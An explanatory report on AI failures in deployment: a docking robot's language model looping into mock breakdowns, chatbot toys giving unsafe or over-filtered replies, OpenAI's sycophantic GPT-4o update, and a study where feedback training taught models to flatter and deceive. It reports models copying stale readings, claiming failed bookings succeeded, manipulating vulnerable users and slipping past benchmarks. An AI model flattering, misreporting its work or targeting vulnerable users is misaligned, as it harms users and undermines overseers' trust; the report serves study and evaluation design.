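The model's first reply was sensible. It reported that the robot was not docked, an attempt to dock had timed out, and the battery was at 19% and not charging. It suggested making sure the dock was visible, trying again, and having a person move the robot closer if that failed. After the second failure, it recommended human help first, as well as checking for obstacles and whether the dock had power. Both replies ended by asking whether to try again, and the program responded with the original instruction.

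The published trace then skips to what the model counted as its 21st attempt. That reply imitated a computer crash, with a message that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". The 22nd included the question of whether a robot that docks in an empty room makes a sound. The 23rd was a therapist's report on a patient with "docking anxiety", the 24th was a play with reviews, and the 25th was a musical with a song about failing to find the dock. Some of these replies also included calls for technical support, now as part of the joke.

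The humorous crash reports, plays and songs all contained the same facts: the battery was at 19%, the voltage was 14.11 volts, the current was −0.91 amps and docking had timed out. The figures exactly matched those in the second reply. The battery should drain while the robot is drawing current, so the model may have stopped taking new readings and copied the old ones. The trace shows what the model wrote but not which tools it used, so it isn't enough to confirm this.

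The text is not good evidence that the model was distressed or conscious. The text borrows a line from the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the tune of a song from *Cats*. Language models learn to produce familiar kinds of writing, including stories about malfunctioning robots.

### A likely mechanism

Sharrock and colleagues do not explain the spiral in detail. Judging from the trace and from experiments with other models, the most likely explanation is that the model kept receiving its own earlier text, got no new information and had no way to stop.

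The replies counted the attempts correctly from one to the next even though the instruction never included a number, which is strong evidence that the model received its earlier text. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so each joke would have made another joke more likely. A model's long conversations with people can drift for a similar reason, although a person adds something new with each message.

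*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) provides the best evidence about the lack of new information. The researchers gave language models a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, in which the position of each part determines whether others can move. In a simulated version, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked a part to move, then received a report of the result. It solved the puzzle in 23% of trials when the reports were accurate, and did so almost three times as often when the researchers reversed 40% of the reports at random.

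False information seems to have helped by breaking up repetition. With accurate reports, about 80% of trials contained a loop, meaning a repeated sequence of at least three actions. That share fell by about a quarter when 40% of reports were false. Zenkri and Brock suggest that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the model receives the same state again and nothing new prompts a different action. A failed docking attempt likewise leaves the battery reading unchanged.

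The comparison is limited because the link between loops and failure in the puzzle was a correlation, and the experiments used older models from one company. The experiments also concern repeated actions, so they may help explain why Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept trying to dock, but not why its writing about docking became more and more elaborate and included a musical.

The model had asked for human help twice by the end of its second reply. In an ordinary chat, somebody would have answered, but this program treated a request for help like any other reply and issued the instruction again instead of stopping.

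Deleting the earlier text might have prevented the comedy, but it could have made the repetition worse. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on four versions of a task that involved putting a block in a box. With a record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in all four. Without the record, it failed twice, both times because it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful attempts to place it. Each failed run lasted more than three hours. A model needs a record of what it has already tried and an alternative when nothing has worked.

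### What newer models do

Andon Labs could not recreate the breakdown in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but it wrote nothing like the earlier monologues. This suggests that the behaviour became milder, but Sharrock and colleagues do not report how many times they tried to recreate the breakdown, so it is unclear how rare it is.

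Language models have since become much better at controlling robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 0.88% on RoboDojo, a set of simulated handling tasks, while GPT-6 Astra reached 22.48%. The best of 40 specialised robot policies scored 19.34%. In navigation, the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that Astra succeeded in 92% of direction-following trials and 82% of object searches, although the searches included long detours. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine models drove a simulated humanoid robot. All nine earned full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, but in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they put only five dishes in the rack.

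These tests differ too much from Butter-Bench to compare scores directly, but they show that repeated failure remains a problem even for strong models. Huang and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on stacking bowls. All four scored zero, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. *SpatialWorld* (2026) describes a model in a simulated home that hit a wall and kept trying to move forward.

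Physical robots also have limited time, since a robot with a draining battery cannot keep retrying until something works. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains that Astra has to pause for seconds before each movement. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which covers eight physical robot set-ups, concludes that the model is competent but not yet practical.

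### Counting failures and reading the reasoning

Andon Labs staff discovered the docking spiral by reading what the model had written. They learned a great deal about the incident this way, but somebody had to read pages of text. A simple counter could have raised an alarm much earlier, after three failed attempts to dock. The model was still giving sensible advice on the second attempt, and the first published page of mock breakdown came on the 21st.

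Developers of software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on computers, already use similar counters. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines a repetitive action as the same tool call, with identical settings, on at least three consecutive turns. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that sends the model a reminder after five such turns.

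Applied literally, either rule could have missed the docking problem. In its first reply, the model described checking the robot's status before trying to dock and again afterwards. If it did the same every time, the two counts would have developed like this:

| Instruction | Tool calls | Longest run of identical calls | Failed docking attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | status, dock, status | 1 | 1 |
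| 2nd | status, dock, status | 2 | 2 |
| 3rd | status, dock, status | 2 | 3 (alarm) |
| 21st | status, dock, status | 2 | 21 |

The status checks interrupt every run of docking attempts, so the longest run never reaches three. The counter should ignore actions that only take readings and reset only when the robot docks. It should also count the robot's actual tool calls, since a model that copies old readings might also report attempts it did not make.

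Three failures in a row is a reasonable threshold because docking sometimes fails by chance. Suppose a robot returns to a working dock ten times a day and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, an alarm would go off about once a day if set to one failure, every ten days if set to two in a row, and every hundred days if set to three. A bag blocking the dock would make every attempt fail, but the alarm would then be correct.

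The alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes automatic notices sent to a model when it has repeated a call three times or met the same error again without recovering effectively. They include advice to examine the previous result before retrying. That could help a model that has overlooked another option, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 had already worked out that it needed a person. When the dock is broken, the program should stop issuing the instruction and notify staff.

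A firm limit on the number of attempts would at least have ended the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched 6,549 software projects that use language-model agents and found 68 cases in which an agent could repeat itself endlessly, all of which lacked an effective limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a maximum number of steps and gives 50 as an example. At three tool calls per instruction, a 50-step limit would have stopped the robot during its 17th attempt to dock.

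Counters cannot detect a harmful action that happens only once, such as driving off a stair or leaving before a user has taken the butter. They also miss longer cycles, like those in Zenkri and Brock's puzzle, unless they count repeated sequences as well as repeated actions.

Written reasoning can also show why a robot failed. On video, the robot that went down the stairs because the model did not account for its wheels might look much like the one that fell while approaching to take a photograph, but the first needed a better description of its body and the second needed finer control or an edge sensor. Written reasoning may become less informative, however. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests of new models indicate several properties that allow monitoring are weakening.

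## Talking toys that left their script

Andon Labs' staff could diagnose the docking robot by reading what its language model had written. When a similar model speaks through a soft toy, the only person who hears it may be a child too young to read. Older talking toys were easier to check. Mattel's Hello Barbie, sold in 2015, sent a child's words to a server that chose a reply from thousands of lines prepared by writers. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) explains that a toy with a language model composes a new reply each time, so nobody can read all its lines before it goes on sale.

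CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) cites a December 2025 survey of 1,004 American parents with children aged eight or under, 49% of whom had bought an AI toy or were considering one.

### From microphone to voice

A typical talking toy depends on five components, some inside the toy and others on the servers of several companies. The first is a microphone, which needs a trigger to start recording. FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear, records while the user holds a button in its paw. Miko 3, a small wheeled robot, starts recording after a wake phrase. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the chatbot of the same name, records whenever it is switched on, and it surprised Murray and colleagues by joining a nearby conversation.

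Speech recognition software then turns the recording into text. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own wake phrase as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a tester asked it to dance, it described a dance move from the game, even though the user's age was set to five. The testers could identify the cause because Miko 3's screen shows the words it has recognised.

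The text goes to a language model, along with a system prompt and often the earlier conversation. Most of the makers in these tests rented a general-purpose model from another company. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and owners could switch to other models on a website. The Miko Mini's engineers, however, told WSB-TV that they had designed its model from scratch. Renting a model is a continuing expense, which may be why six of the eight toys listed in *AI Teddy Bears*, a forum investigation, came with a subscription.

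The system prompt instructs the model to talk in a way that suits children, but it does not remove what the model learned from text written for adults. The prompt can also fail to establish the toy's character. Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti* is named after toys that had this problem.

A safety filter checks the child's words, the model's reply or both. It is usually a second, smaller model that sorts text into categories such as sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the text scores above a threshold in any category, the toy gives a substitute reply. The main language model has also learned to refuse some requests, so a listener cannot tell whether a refusal came from the filter or the main model.

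Finally, speech synthesis turns the reply into spoken audio. It can use the wrong voice, start too late or go on for so long that a child has no chance to speak.

An error early in this chain can make the toy fluently answer a question nobody asked. The same odd behaviour can also have several causes. When a tester told Miko 3 that they wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company had designed this to hold a child's attention. The software may have treated "play" as a request for music.

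### Kumma's short and long conversations

Murray and colleagues at the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four toys, one of which could not stay online long enough to test. They asked the other three about dangerous objects and adult subjects, first at the start of a conversation and then during sessions of ten minutes to an hour. Only adults took part in these tests, although Tribune Online's *‘I can’t help you kill yourself’* later referred to reports that Kumma had told a child how to light a match.

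When using GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where people usually keep knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes also advising them to ask an adult. When using a model from the French company Mistral, it explained how to light a match. Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare* attributes both kinds of answer to the Mistral model, but PIRG's report says Kumma was using GPT-4o when the testers asked where to find the objects.

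Kumma gave the match instructions with a safety warning, in the style of a playful friend talking to a small child. This suggests that the system prompt influenced the model's tone more than which subjects it would discuss. A maker who checked only whether Kumma sounded suitable for children could have missed the problem.

Kumma's answers about sex depended on the length of the conversation. Early on, it usually gave a little information about an adult subject and then suggested another. In longer sessions with GPT-4o, it discussed sexual practices in detail. The testers had raised sexual topics, in one case persistently, but Kumma added others they had not mentioned, including teacher-student and parent-child role play. It also asked what the user would like to explore.

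Murray and colleagues link this to a weakness OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, that a model's safety training may become less reliable over a long exchange. A chatbot's loss of its assigned character and limits during a conversation is called persona drift. The text of the conversation probably contributed to Kumma's drift. Each explicit answer became part of the text the model was continuing and made another more likely, as happened with the jokes about docking. Kumma's follow-up questions also encouraged the tester to stay on the subject.

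The other toys' behaviour is consistent with this explanation. Miko 3 kept little or nothing from one question to the next, so a long session was more like a series of short ones, and it kept deflecting adult subjects. Curio's Grok held longer conversations but still refused to discuss weapons, so drift isn't inevitable. However, the toys had different prompts and filters and probably different models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of memory. A better test would ask Kumma a question from late in a session twice, once with the earlier conversation and once without it.

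### Kumma's withdrawal and return

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day for violating its policies, which forbid developers from exposing minors to sexual or violent content. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but Futurism reported that it then suspended sales of all its products and began a company-wide safety audit.

Kumma was back on sale about a week later. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, PIRG retested it in December and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. FoloToy said its updates had meaningfully improved the toy's behaviour and quoted PIRG's description of it as "better behaved".

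The retest is good evidence that FoloToy changed something, but weaker evidence that it solved the general problem. By then, the industry knew which subjects had caused the scandal, and a maker can block those subjects without making the toy more reliable on others. New questions and more hour-long sessions would test the toy more strictly.

The suspension also showed that a model's supplier can act faster than a regulator, at least when it knows who its customer is, which is not always the case. The box of the Alilo Smart Bunny, a toy rabbit, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo. If the label is correct, Alilo may be getting the model through another company. In March 2026, PIRG concluded in another report, covered by Futurism, that leading AI companies were doing little to check how paying developers used their models.

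### Gabbo and "I love you"

Testers who look for dangerous advice can overlook how a toy responds to affection. Researchers at the University of Cambridge spent a year studying AI toys and children up to age five. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, they carried out structured observation of children with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, as well as an online survey and focus groups of early-years educators. The 14 children they observed were meeting the toy for the first time and played with it alongside a parent or carer.

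When a five-year-old told the talking toy Gabbo, "I love you," it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided," and asked how the child would like to proceed. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (March 2026) describes the exchange, as does Dezeen (2026).

The reply sounds like a notice to an adult who has broken a website's rules. A filter may have classed a declaration of love as romantic content and substituted a standard warning. Or the language model itself may have produced the warning, perhaps because its system prompt contained rules about romance and it treated the child's words as a breach. In either case, a rule meant to protect children would have been applied to ordinary affection. Curio could find out which happened by checking whether the model or other software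 produced the sentence.

Gabbo's answer to a three-year-old who said "I'm sad" probably had a different cause. UNB reports that the toy told the child not to worry, described itself as a happy little bot and suggested carrying on with the fun. The toy need not have malfunctioned, because an instruction to be cheerful would be enough to produce this reply if nothing in the prompt covered sadness. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, warned that such replies could leave a child without comfort or adult support.

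Grem, another Curio toy, responded to affection more warmly than Gabbo did. The writer Arwa Mahdawi kept a Grem at home for a week, and Longreads recounts that when a child told the toy she loved it, it replied, "I love you too!" At bedtime, the child said that Grem would always be there for her. Grem's reply may encourage a child to believe that the toy has feelings. In a poll by Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews media for families, 56% of parents said they did not want AI toys to serve as companions and 22% said they did. A developer therefore has to decide what a good answer would be before testing whether the toy gives it.

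In response to the Cambridge findings, Curio said that it builds its products around parental control and transparency, and that research into how children interact with AI is a top priority. It has also said it supports clearer industry standards on emotional safeguards and independent evaluation. These statements do not explain the notice about guidelines.

### Emergency advice from My Baby Bunny

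In November 2026, the BBC journalist Nicola Bryan tested My Baby Bunny, a plush toy also known as Doubao. It costs about £75 in the UK and is advertised as suitable for three-year-olds. According to NDTV's *AI Toy For Children Makes Chilling 'Killing You' Remark When Stress Tested*, Bryan first asked where babies come from, and the toy gave a simple biological answer. After two follow-up questions, it refused to give "explicit sexual details". Bryan then asked what "sexual" meant.

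The toy expressed sympathy for Bryan's feelings and said, "I can't help with killing you." It advised her to call emergency services, find a trusted person and move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'* adds that the toy apologised when she pointed out that she had not mentioned self-harm.

The sentence sounds like a threat on its own, but the reply also contains sympathy, a refusal to help and directions to emergency support, which make it look like a safety response to a suicidal person. The odd wording suggests that a model generated or translated it, since a person preparing a standard message would be unlikely to write "killing you".

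It is less clear why the response appeared. IBTimes UK suggests that the safety system misinterpreted the conversation. If so, the toy may have recognised the question correctly but classified it as self-harm instead of sexual content. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* says the toy apparently misheard, which is also plausible because "sexual" sounds a little like "suicidal". In that case, the filter could have worked correctly on the wrong word. TechRadar also places the remark directly after the question about babies, omitting the refusal in between.

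The toy itself introduced the word "sexual" in that refusal. A child may well ask what an unfamiliar word means, so this sequence could occur even if the child had no interest in adult subjects. A plainer refusal, such as suggesting that the child ask a grown-up, would not have prompted the question.

A record of the recognised text would probably show whether the toy misheard the question. If the text contained "sexual", mishearing could be ruled out. But the BBC could not request this record because it could not identify the toy's manufacturer. TecnoAndroid's *My Baby Bunny, il peluche AI che equivoca una domanda innocente* says that online searches and enquiries to the seller and industry contacts all failed. A tester could still check for mishearing by playing the same recorded question many times and then having several people ask it. If the toy gave the response only to one person's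 pronunciation, mishearing would be the more likely cause.

Kumma's safeguards failed to stop harmful content, while My Baby Bunny's apparently raised a false alarm. Making a filter more sensitive can reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. A mistaken message about suicide may only puzzle an adult using a chatbot, but coming from a toy, it can introduce a three-year-old to the idea.

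Changing the substitute reply may help more than adjusting the filter. Miko 3 often said that a grown-up could explain something better, and this reply does little harm even if the filter has chosen the wrong category. It would not be enough for a child in danger, so the toy would also need to alert a parent. None of the three toys PIRG tested in 2025 could do this automatically. Curio's app let parents read transcripts, but they had to look for problems themselves.

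### Why one answer is not enough

A producer at the Atlanta television station WSB-TV asked the Alilo rabbit where to find matches in the house. It declined to answer and said it was there to help with stories and learning. When the reporter Justin Gray asked a similar question on another occasion, the rabbit named a likely place and offered to explain how matches work. Alilo did not reply to the station's request for comment.

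On its own, the toy's first answer to WSB-TV would have suggested that it refused to discuss matches, and the second that it had no safeguard. Language models can answer the same question differently because they usually choose each word partly at random from a range of likely ones. The earlier conversation and small differences in wording also affect the answer. WSB-TV's two questions were not identical, so chance may not be the whole explanation.

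Even if the two trials had been identical and independent, one unsafe answer out of two would reveal very little about how often the toy fails. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 99%. Repeating the question would narrow it. Suppose a toy gives an unsafe answer 30% of the time:

| Independent trials | Chance that every answer is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 17% |
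| 10 | 3% |

Ten trials would therefore probably expose a failure this common, but they could easily miss a rare one. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%. Each trial should also start with a new conversation, because a refusal or an unsafe answer can influence the next reply.

One failure is enough to prove that a toy can fail. PIRG did not need a failure rate to show that Kumma could discuss sexual role play, and the BBC did not need one to show that My Baby Bunny could give advice about suicide to someone who had not mentioned it. But a maker needs a failure rate to show that an update has worked, and a parent needs one to compare two toys.

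PIRG also tested the Alilo rabbit in December 2025. Futurism reports that the toy defined a sexual term when asked and raised new sexual subjects unprompted. Two independent groups have therefore found gaps in its safeguards.

### What different tests can find

Scripted questions are quick to repeat and let testers compare toys directly. Grem left the explanation to grown-ups when the BBC asked it about babies, and advised talking to an adult when asked about running away. But scripted questions cover only what their writer thought to ask. A list of questions about knives, drugs and sex would have missed Gabbo's response to affection.

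Long sessions can reveal drift, but repeating them is slow because each takes up to an hour and counts as only one trial. Watching children play with a toy shows how it handles unclear speech, sudden changes of subject and pretend play. The Cambridge researchers found that Gabbo struggled with social play, partly because it could not always tell a child from a parent. It also struggled with pretend play. When a child said it was time for the toy to go to sleep, Gabbo replied that it did not sleep. Adults have to test sexual and suicidal subjects, because researchers can't ethically steer a young child towards them.

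The BBC also left Grem and My Baby Bunny with a family in Newport for a week. N1's *Pitali su AI igračku za trogodišnjake što znači jedna riječ* reports that the parents, who had three young children, noticed no worrying answers but were disappointed with the toys. Grem talked so much that the children had trouble interrupting, and My Baby Bunny was often slow to respond. These faults largely determined whether the toys were any fun, though a short scripted test might have recorded them as minor.

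The week without alarming replies is consistent with Bryan's result. If a toy gave an alarming reply once in a thousand exchanges, a family that had 50 exchanges a day with it would have about a 70% chance of hearing none in seven days. The children may also never have asked the kind of question that triggered the emergency advice. Across thousands of families, though, a one-in-a-thousand reply would occur every day.

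Common Sense Media tested the AI toys Grem, Miko 3 and Bondu and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate. This percentage depends on which questions the testers chose and what they considered inappropriate, so it does not measure how often a child would hear something unsuitable in ordinary use. The group advised against AI toys for children aged five and under and urged caution up to the age of 12.

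Parents have fewer ways to check a toy than these testers do, and the tools they get can mislead them. Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when Murray and colleagues had used the robot for more than an hour. The daily limit, a paid feature, did not stop the robot because it applied only to a section of the smartphone app.

### Toy rules in late 2026

Toy safety rules developed mainly around physical hazards, such as sharp edges, small parts and toxic chemicals. An inspector can measure the lead in a paint sample and expect the rest of the batch to be similar, but a conversational toy may answer differently an hour later. Its maker can also change the model on a server after the toy has passed its tests.

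The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Government steps up action to protect children as AI-enabled toys emerge* announced a call for evidence on toy safety, including AI toys, which ran from 6 July to 6 October 2026. In November, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported an investigation into a plush bunny for toddlers that had given sexualised answers. The bunny was one of at least 28 chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

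Later that month, 52 MPs and peers called for shops to stop selling chatbot toys until they were proven safe. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) also describes a toy that repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. Prompting a toy this way is closer to misuse than to emergent behaviour, but an older child could do the same to frighten a younger one.

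The European Union has gone further, adopting a new Toy Safety Regulation on 26 November 2025, although much of it does not yet apply. According to Origo's *Vége a tüdőt károsító, hormonrendszert megzavaró anyagok jelenlétének a gyerekjátékokban* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but manufacturers do not have to comply until 1 August 2030. Every toy will then need a digital product passport containing safety and compliance information. Shoppers will be able to open it through a QR code or similar link, and customs officers will be able to check it. The passport should make it harder to sell a toy whose maker nobody can identify.

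The regulation leaves most questions about AI to other laws. The EU's AI Act classes toys that incorporate AI systems as high-risk (Lomba, 2026, *Regulating Toys In The Digital Era*). Their makers will have to manage risks continuously, document the system, provide for human oversight and ensure the system can log events, though these duties do not yet apply to toys. Logs could help explain a case like My Baby Bunny's if they included the recognised text and the filter's decision.

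Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* notes that the AI Act also bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children. That ban is already in force. It would clearly cover a toy that urged a child to play with matches, but it may not cover one that only says where matches are kept. Gabbo's notice about guidelines and My Baby Bunny's emergency advice did not encourage anything dangerous, so the ban would probably not apply to them.

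In the United States, independent laboratories must test children's products against federal safety standards, and companies need a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data online. Neither requirement covers what a toy may say. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots might affect children and teenagers. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 12 March urged the FTC to use its full authority against toy companies that use unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could use that authority against a toy maker whose safety claims are false, but FoloToy's website did not claim strong safeguards when PIRG tested Kumma.

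Lawmakers have also proposed restricting the products themselves. In October 2025, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. In January 2026, California's Senate unanimously passed a bill to stop chatbots from exposing children to sexually explicit material and sent it to the state Assembly. Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy* offers states a model bill that would prohibit AI toys altogether. With a ban, no one would have to decide how many clean conversations are enough, but it would also rule out toys that some educators in the Cambridge study thought might help with language learning.

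## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Flattery is harder to notice than the talking toys' worst answers, which were easy to recognise as failures once an adult heard them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised and agreed with people so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy when it comes at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

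Many people used ChatGPT as a confidant, though OpenAI did not sell it as a companion. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus for the company. The update flattered these users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

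### From release to rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying users would follow. OpenAI published its first account that day and its second on 2 May.

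Users noticed the change because it was blatant. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes someone who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking the truth so clearly. These examples come from users' own posts, so they don't show how often such replies occurred.

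The rollback restored a model that was still sycophantic. This earlier version dated from late March, and OpenAI had announced it in a single tweet, which Willison (2025) complained about at the time in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*. In April, OpenAI described this version as more balanced, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

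### How approval can outweigh candour

OpenAI first trains a chat model to imitate good answers. Then the model writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

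The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user plans to spend all their savings on opening a café. One answer points out the risks and another praises the plan. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 from the main signal and another from the user-approval signal. Its total reward is (1 − w) × main score + w × approval score, where w is the weight on approval.

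| Answer | Main signal | Approval | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

When w passes 0.375, the answers swap rank and training starts to favour praise, even though the answers and the scores each signal gives them stay the same.

OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. In the example, this could happen if three changes each added 0.15 to the weight on approval. The candid answer would still score higher after any one or two of them, but all three would bring the weight to 0.45, where the flattering answer scores higher.

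The swap also happens at a higher weight for questions with a definite answer. Suppose the main signal gives a correct sum 1.0 and an agreeable but wrong one 0.1, with the same approval scores as before. The wrong answer then scores higher overall only if w exceeds about 0.64. At a weight of 0.5, the model would still learn to do sums correctly while learning to flatter people about their plans, so maths tests would not detect the flattery.

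Users' ratings favour agreement partly because people are usually rating responses to their own ideas. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' clicks and that GPT-4o learned to exploit that model, much as the robot vacuum exploited its missing rear bumper.

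ChatGPT's memory may have made the flattery worse. It can carry information about a user from one conversation to the next, which gives the model more of the user's opinions to echo. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The flattery was emergent because it arose from the balance of rewards and went against OpenAI's written rules. How much each factor contributed is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports the obvious test of retraining the model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions. Georgetown Law also quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

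### Checks that missed the flattery

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release. It started with offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the question sets used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

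Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more specific version of the warning, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

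The safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A user asking for an opinion on a business plan is not malicious, so most of these tests did not cover flattery.

Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Users liked the new version and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back to it each day. But the tests counted thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI had trained the model to earn, so the tests were not an independent check.

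OpenAI released the model because of these figures, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert thinks the mistake is typical of engineers, who trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. Lambert also rejects the suspicion, common among AI researchers at the time, that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. The New York Times investigation complicates this defence, because the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team by April. Even without intending flattery, a company that repeatedly picks the version people return to most will tend to pick a flattering one if people like flattery.

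### Flattery aimed at a few users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. In each round, the model held conversations, and training then made it more likely to answer as it had in the well-rated ones and less likely to answer as it had in the badly rated ones.

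In the first of four settings, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. In the second, users asked for a booking but could not see that the booking tool had failed. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The fourth involved political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four within a few rounds. The model encouraged violence and drug use, said that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Versions of Google's Gemma 2, including one over three times the size of the Llama model, developed similar behaviour.

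Therapy users are unlikely to all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also simulated a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and appropriate advice to everyone else, because this earned the most reward. The result held even when the notes did not mention gullibility.

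A model that flattered only vulnerable users would be hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. Satisfaction figures would look excellent, and the other 98% of users would have nothing to complain about. The public noticed the April update within a weekend because it flattered people so widely.

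Standard tests did little better. The team ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxic-language benchmark on the trained models. Scores often did not change even when all the simulated users had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of therapy users had done so, the trained model scored no differently from the original, probably because the benchmark questions contained none of the cues it had learned to associate with vulnerable users.

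Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results:

- Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.
- Having a second language model discard harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by questioning the weather at their destination.

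A language model acting as a judge could recognise open encouragement of harm in conversations like those used in training, but it was less reliable at recognising subtler nudges. Outsiders could not easily run this check because they would not have the training conversations.

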